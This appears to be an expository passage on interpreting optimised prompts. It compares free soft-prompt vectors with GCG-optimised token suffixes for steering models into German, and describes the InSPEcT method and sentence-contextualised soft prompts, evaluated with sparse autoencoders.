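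Every vector in an optimised text prompt is a token embedding, but the sequence can be unlike anything in the training text. GPT-J's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and its 402 billion training tokens contained at most $4 \times 10^{11}$ of them. Ordinary new sentences are also absent from the training text, but they are built from familiar pairs and phrases. Most neighbouring pairs in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts never occurred in Pythia's training text. The exception was the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the first token of the continuation, which was about as common as pairs in natural text.

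### Free vectors and real tokens on the same objective

The German experiment allows a fairly direct comparison, because Akar used one objective for both kinds of search. The first step was to average the difference between a model's hidden states for German and English question-and-answer pairs. The result is a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards German when one adds it to the hidden states. Adding $\alpha$ times this vector in four layers gives target states $t_{\ell,p}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $p$ is one of the positions between the question and the answer. The search looks for a suffix $s$ of 20 tokens or vectors whose own hidden states $a_{\ell,p}(s)$ match the targets:

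$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\|a_{\ell,p}(s) - t_{\ell,p}\|^2$$

Akar optimised a new suffix for each of 30 questions, using GCG for real tokens and Adam for free vectors. Akar checked the answers with a language-detection program and counted repetitive ones as failures.

| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | German answers, free vectors | German answers, real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 96.67% | 53.33% |
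| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93.33% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70.00% | 96.67% |

Free vectors beat real tokens on Gemma by 13 answers out of 30 at $\alpha = 1$, but the result for real tokens is unstable. Storing the model's weights at higher precision raised it from 53.33% to 70%, a change Akar considers within the normal variation between runs. At $\alpha = 2$, the gap on Gemma was only two answers.

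On Qwen the order reversed at $\alpha = 2$, because the free vectors often made the model return an empty answer. Akar attributes this to the steering vector, which was too strong at this setting and drove the hidden states to extreme values. The free vectors matched their targets more closely than real tokens could, so they would have reproduced this problem more faithfully. As with the image prompts, a better score on the search objective didn't guarantee a better result.

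The comparison doesn't rule out better token suffixes, because GCG changes one token at a time and may have missed them. Another of Akar's experiments suggests that it did miss some, at least among suffixes meant to work for many questions. A single suffix optimised on 20 questions made Gemma answer 73.3% of 30 new questions in German. In a second run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through and GCG continued from there, which raised the figure to 96.7%. The final match to the target states was about the same in both runs, so the objective didn't capture something that affected the answers.

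The quality of the rewriting affected the result, which was 83.3% with Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-5.5 and zero when Llama rewrote the suffix only at the end. GPT-5.5 may have recognised a request for German and written a new one, in which case the readable text isn't really a translation of the original suffix.

### Asking the model for a description

A soft prompt's meaning may be spread over several vectors, and a token-by-token projection would miss it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model write a description of the whole prompt instead. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model twice.

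1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Prepare a text with a few descriptions of other classification tasks, followed by a row of placeholder letters, one for each vector of the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on this text, replace the placeholders' hidden states at a chosen layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue writing.

Llama 2 described a soft prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Ramati and colleagues scored each description by the share of the task's class labels it mentioned and by its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate at its task. To check that the example descriptions weren't supplying the content, the researchers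 also tried an empty text and a nonsensical one. The model still named relevant labels, though in less regular formats.

A model that names the labels may not be describing the prompt. A prompt trained for sentiment classification makes the model write words like "positive" and "negative" anyway, so their appearance is weaker evidence than it seems.

A test on unintended behaviour is more convincing. SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contains words that happen to be associated with particular answers, and models can learn these associations as shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on it and asked the model to describe the features each prompt used. When the description contained one of these words, the model tended to choose the associated answer too often, but there was no such tendency on average when the word was absent. The reported p-value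 of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ overstates the certainty because it pools many saved versions of the same ten prompts, which are not independent. The researchers did not test whether editing a description and converting it back into vectors would change the behaviour, and they note that the descriptions don't necessarily work as prompts.

### Training the vectors inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a post about Google's Gemma 3 4B, describes a way to make soft prompts easier to explain from the outset. It reports training four vectors to reproduce the effect of a known instruction, such as "Be concise." One version placed the vectors before the user's message, as usual. The other placed them in the gap in short sentences such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", and the sentences changed from step to step.

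The two versions closed 97% and 99% of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. The nearest tokens to the usual kind of prompt were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, with cosines of about 0.09. A random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions would have about the same cosine with the nearest of around 262,000 tokens.

When asked what each prompt meant, the model gave answers like "Rewrite" for the usual prompt and "Be concise" for the one trained inside sentences. With an instruction to reply in Spanish, the model described the usual prompt in Spanish, so the prompt affected the description too. For the version trained inside sentences, it wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

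The post also compares the hidden states with those from the written instruction, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The table counts the features shared with the written instruction at layer 17.

| Instruction | Features of the written instruction | Shared by the usual soft prompt | Shared by the prompt trained in sentences |
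|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Reply in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |

The features that only the sentence-trained prompts shared with the written instructions included ones for brevity and for Spanish, so the increase is meaningful. But these prompts still shared only 7% and 13% of the written instructions' features. Training inside sentences also greatly reduced the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the hidden states, bringing it back towards normal. For "Be concise", the error on the usual prompt at layer 17 was about 50 times the error on random tokens, a sign that the prompt had moved the model's hidden states well outside their normal range.

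The counts are harder to interpret for a third target, a literary style produced by a steering vector. The sentence-trained prompt shared 73 of its 92 active features with the steered model. The usual prompt shared only 21, but those were all the active features it had. The steered model had 3,579 active features, so many of these features could have matched by chance.

There was also no written instruction to check the descriptions against. The model's suggestions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which names a real author, but also the name of a person who doesn't seem to exist. One could test such descriptions by using them as prompts and measuring how much of the style they reproduce. According to the post, earlier research on newly trained words used this kind of check, but the post reports no such test for the literary style.
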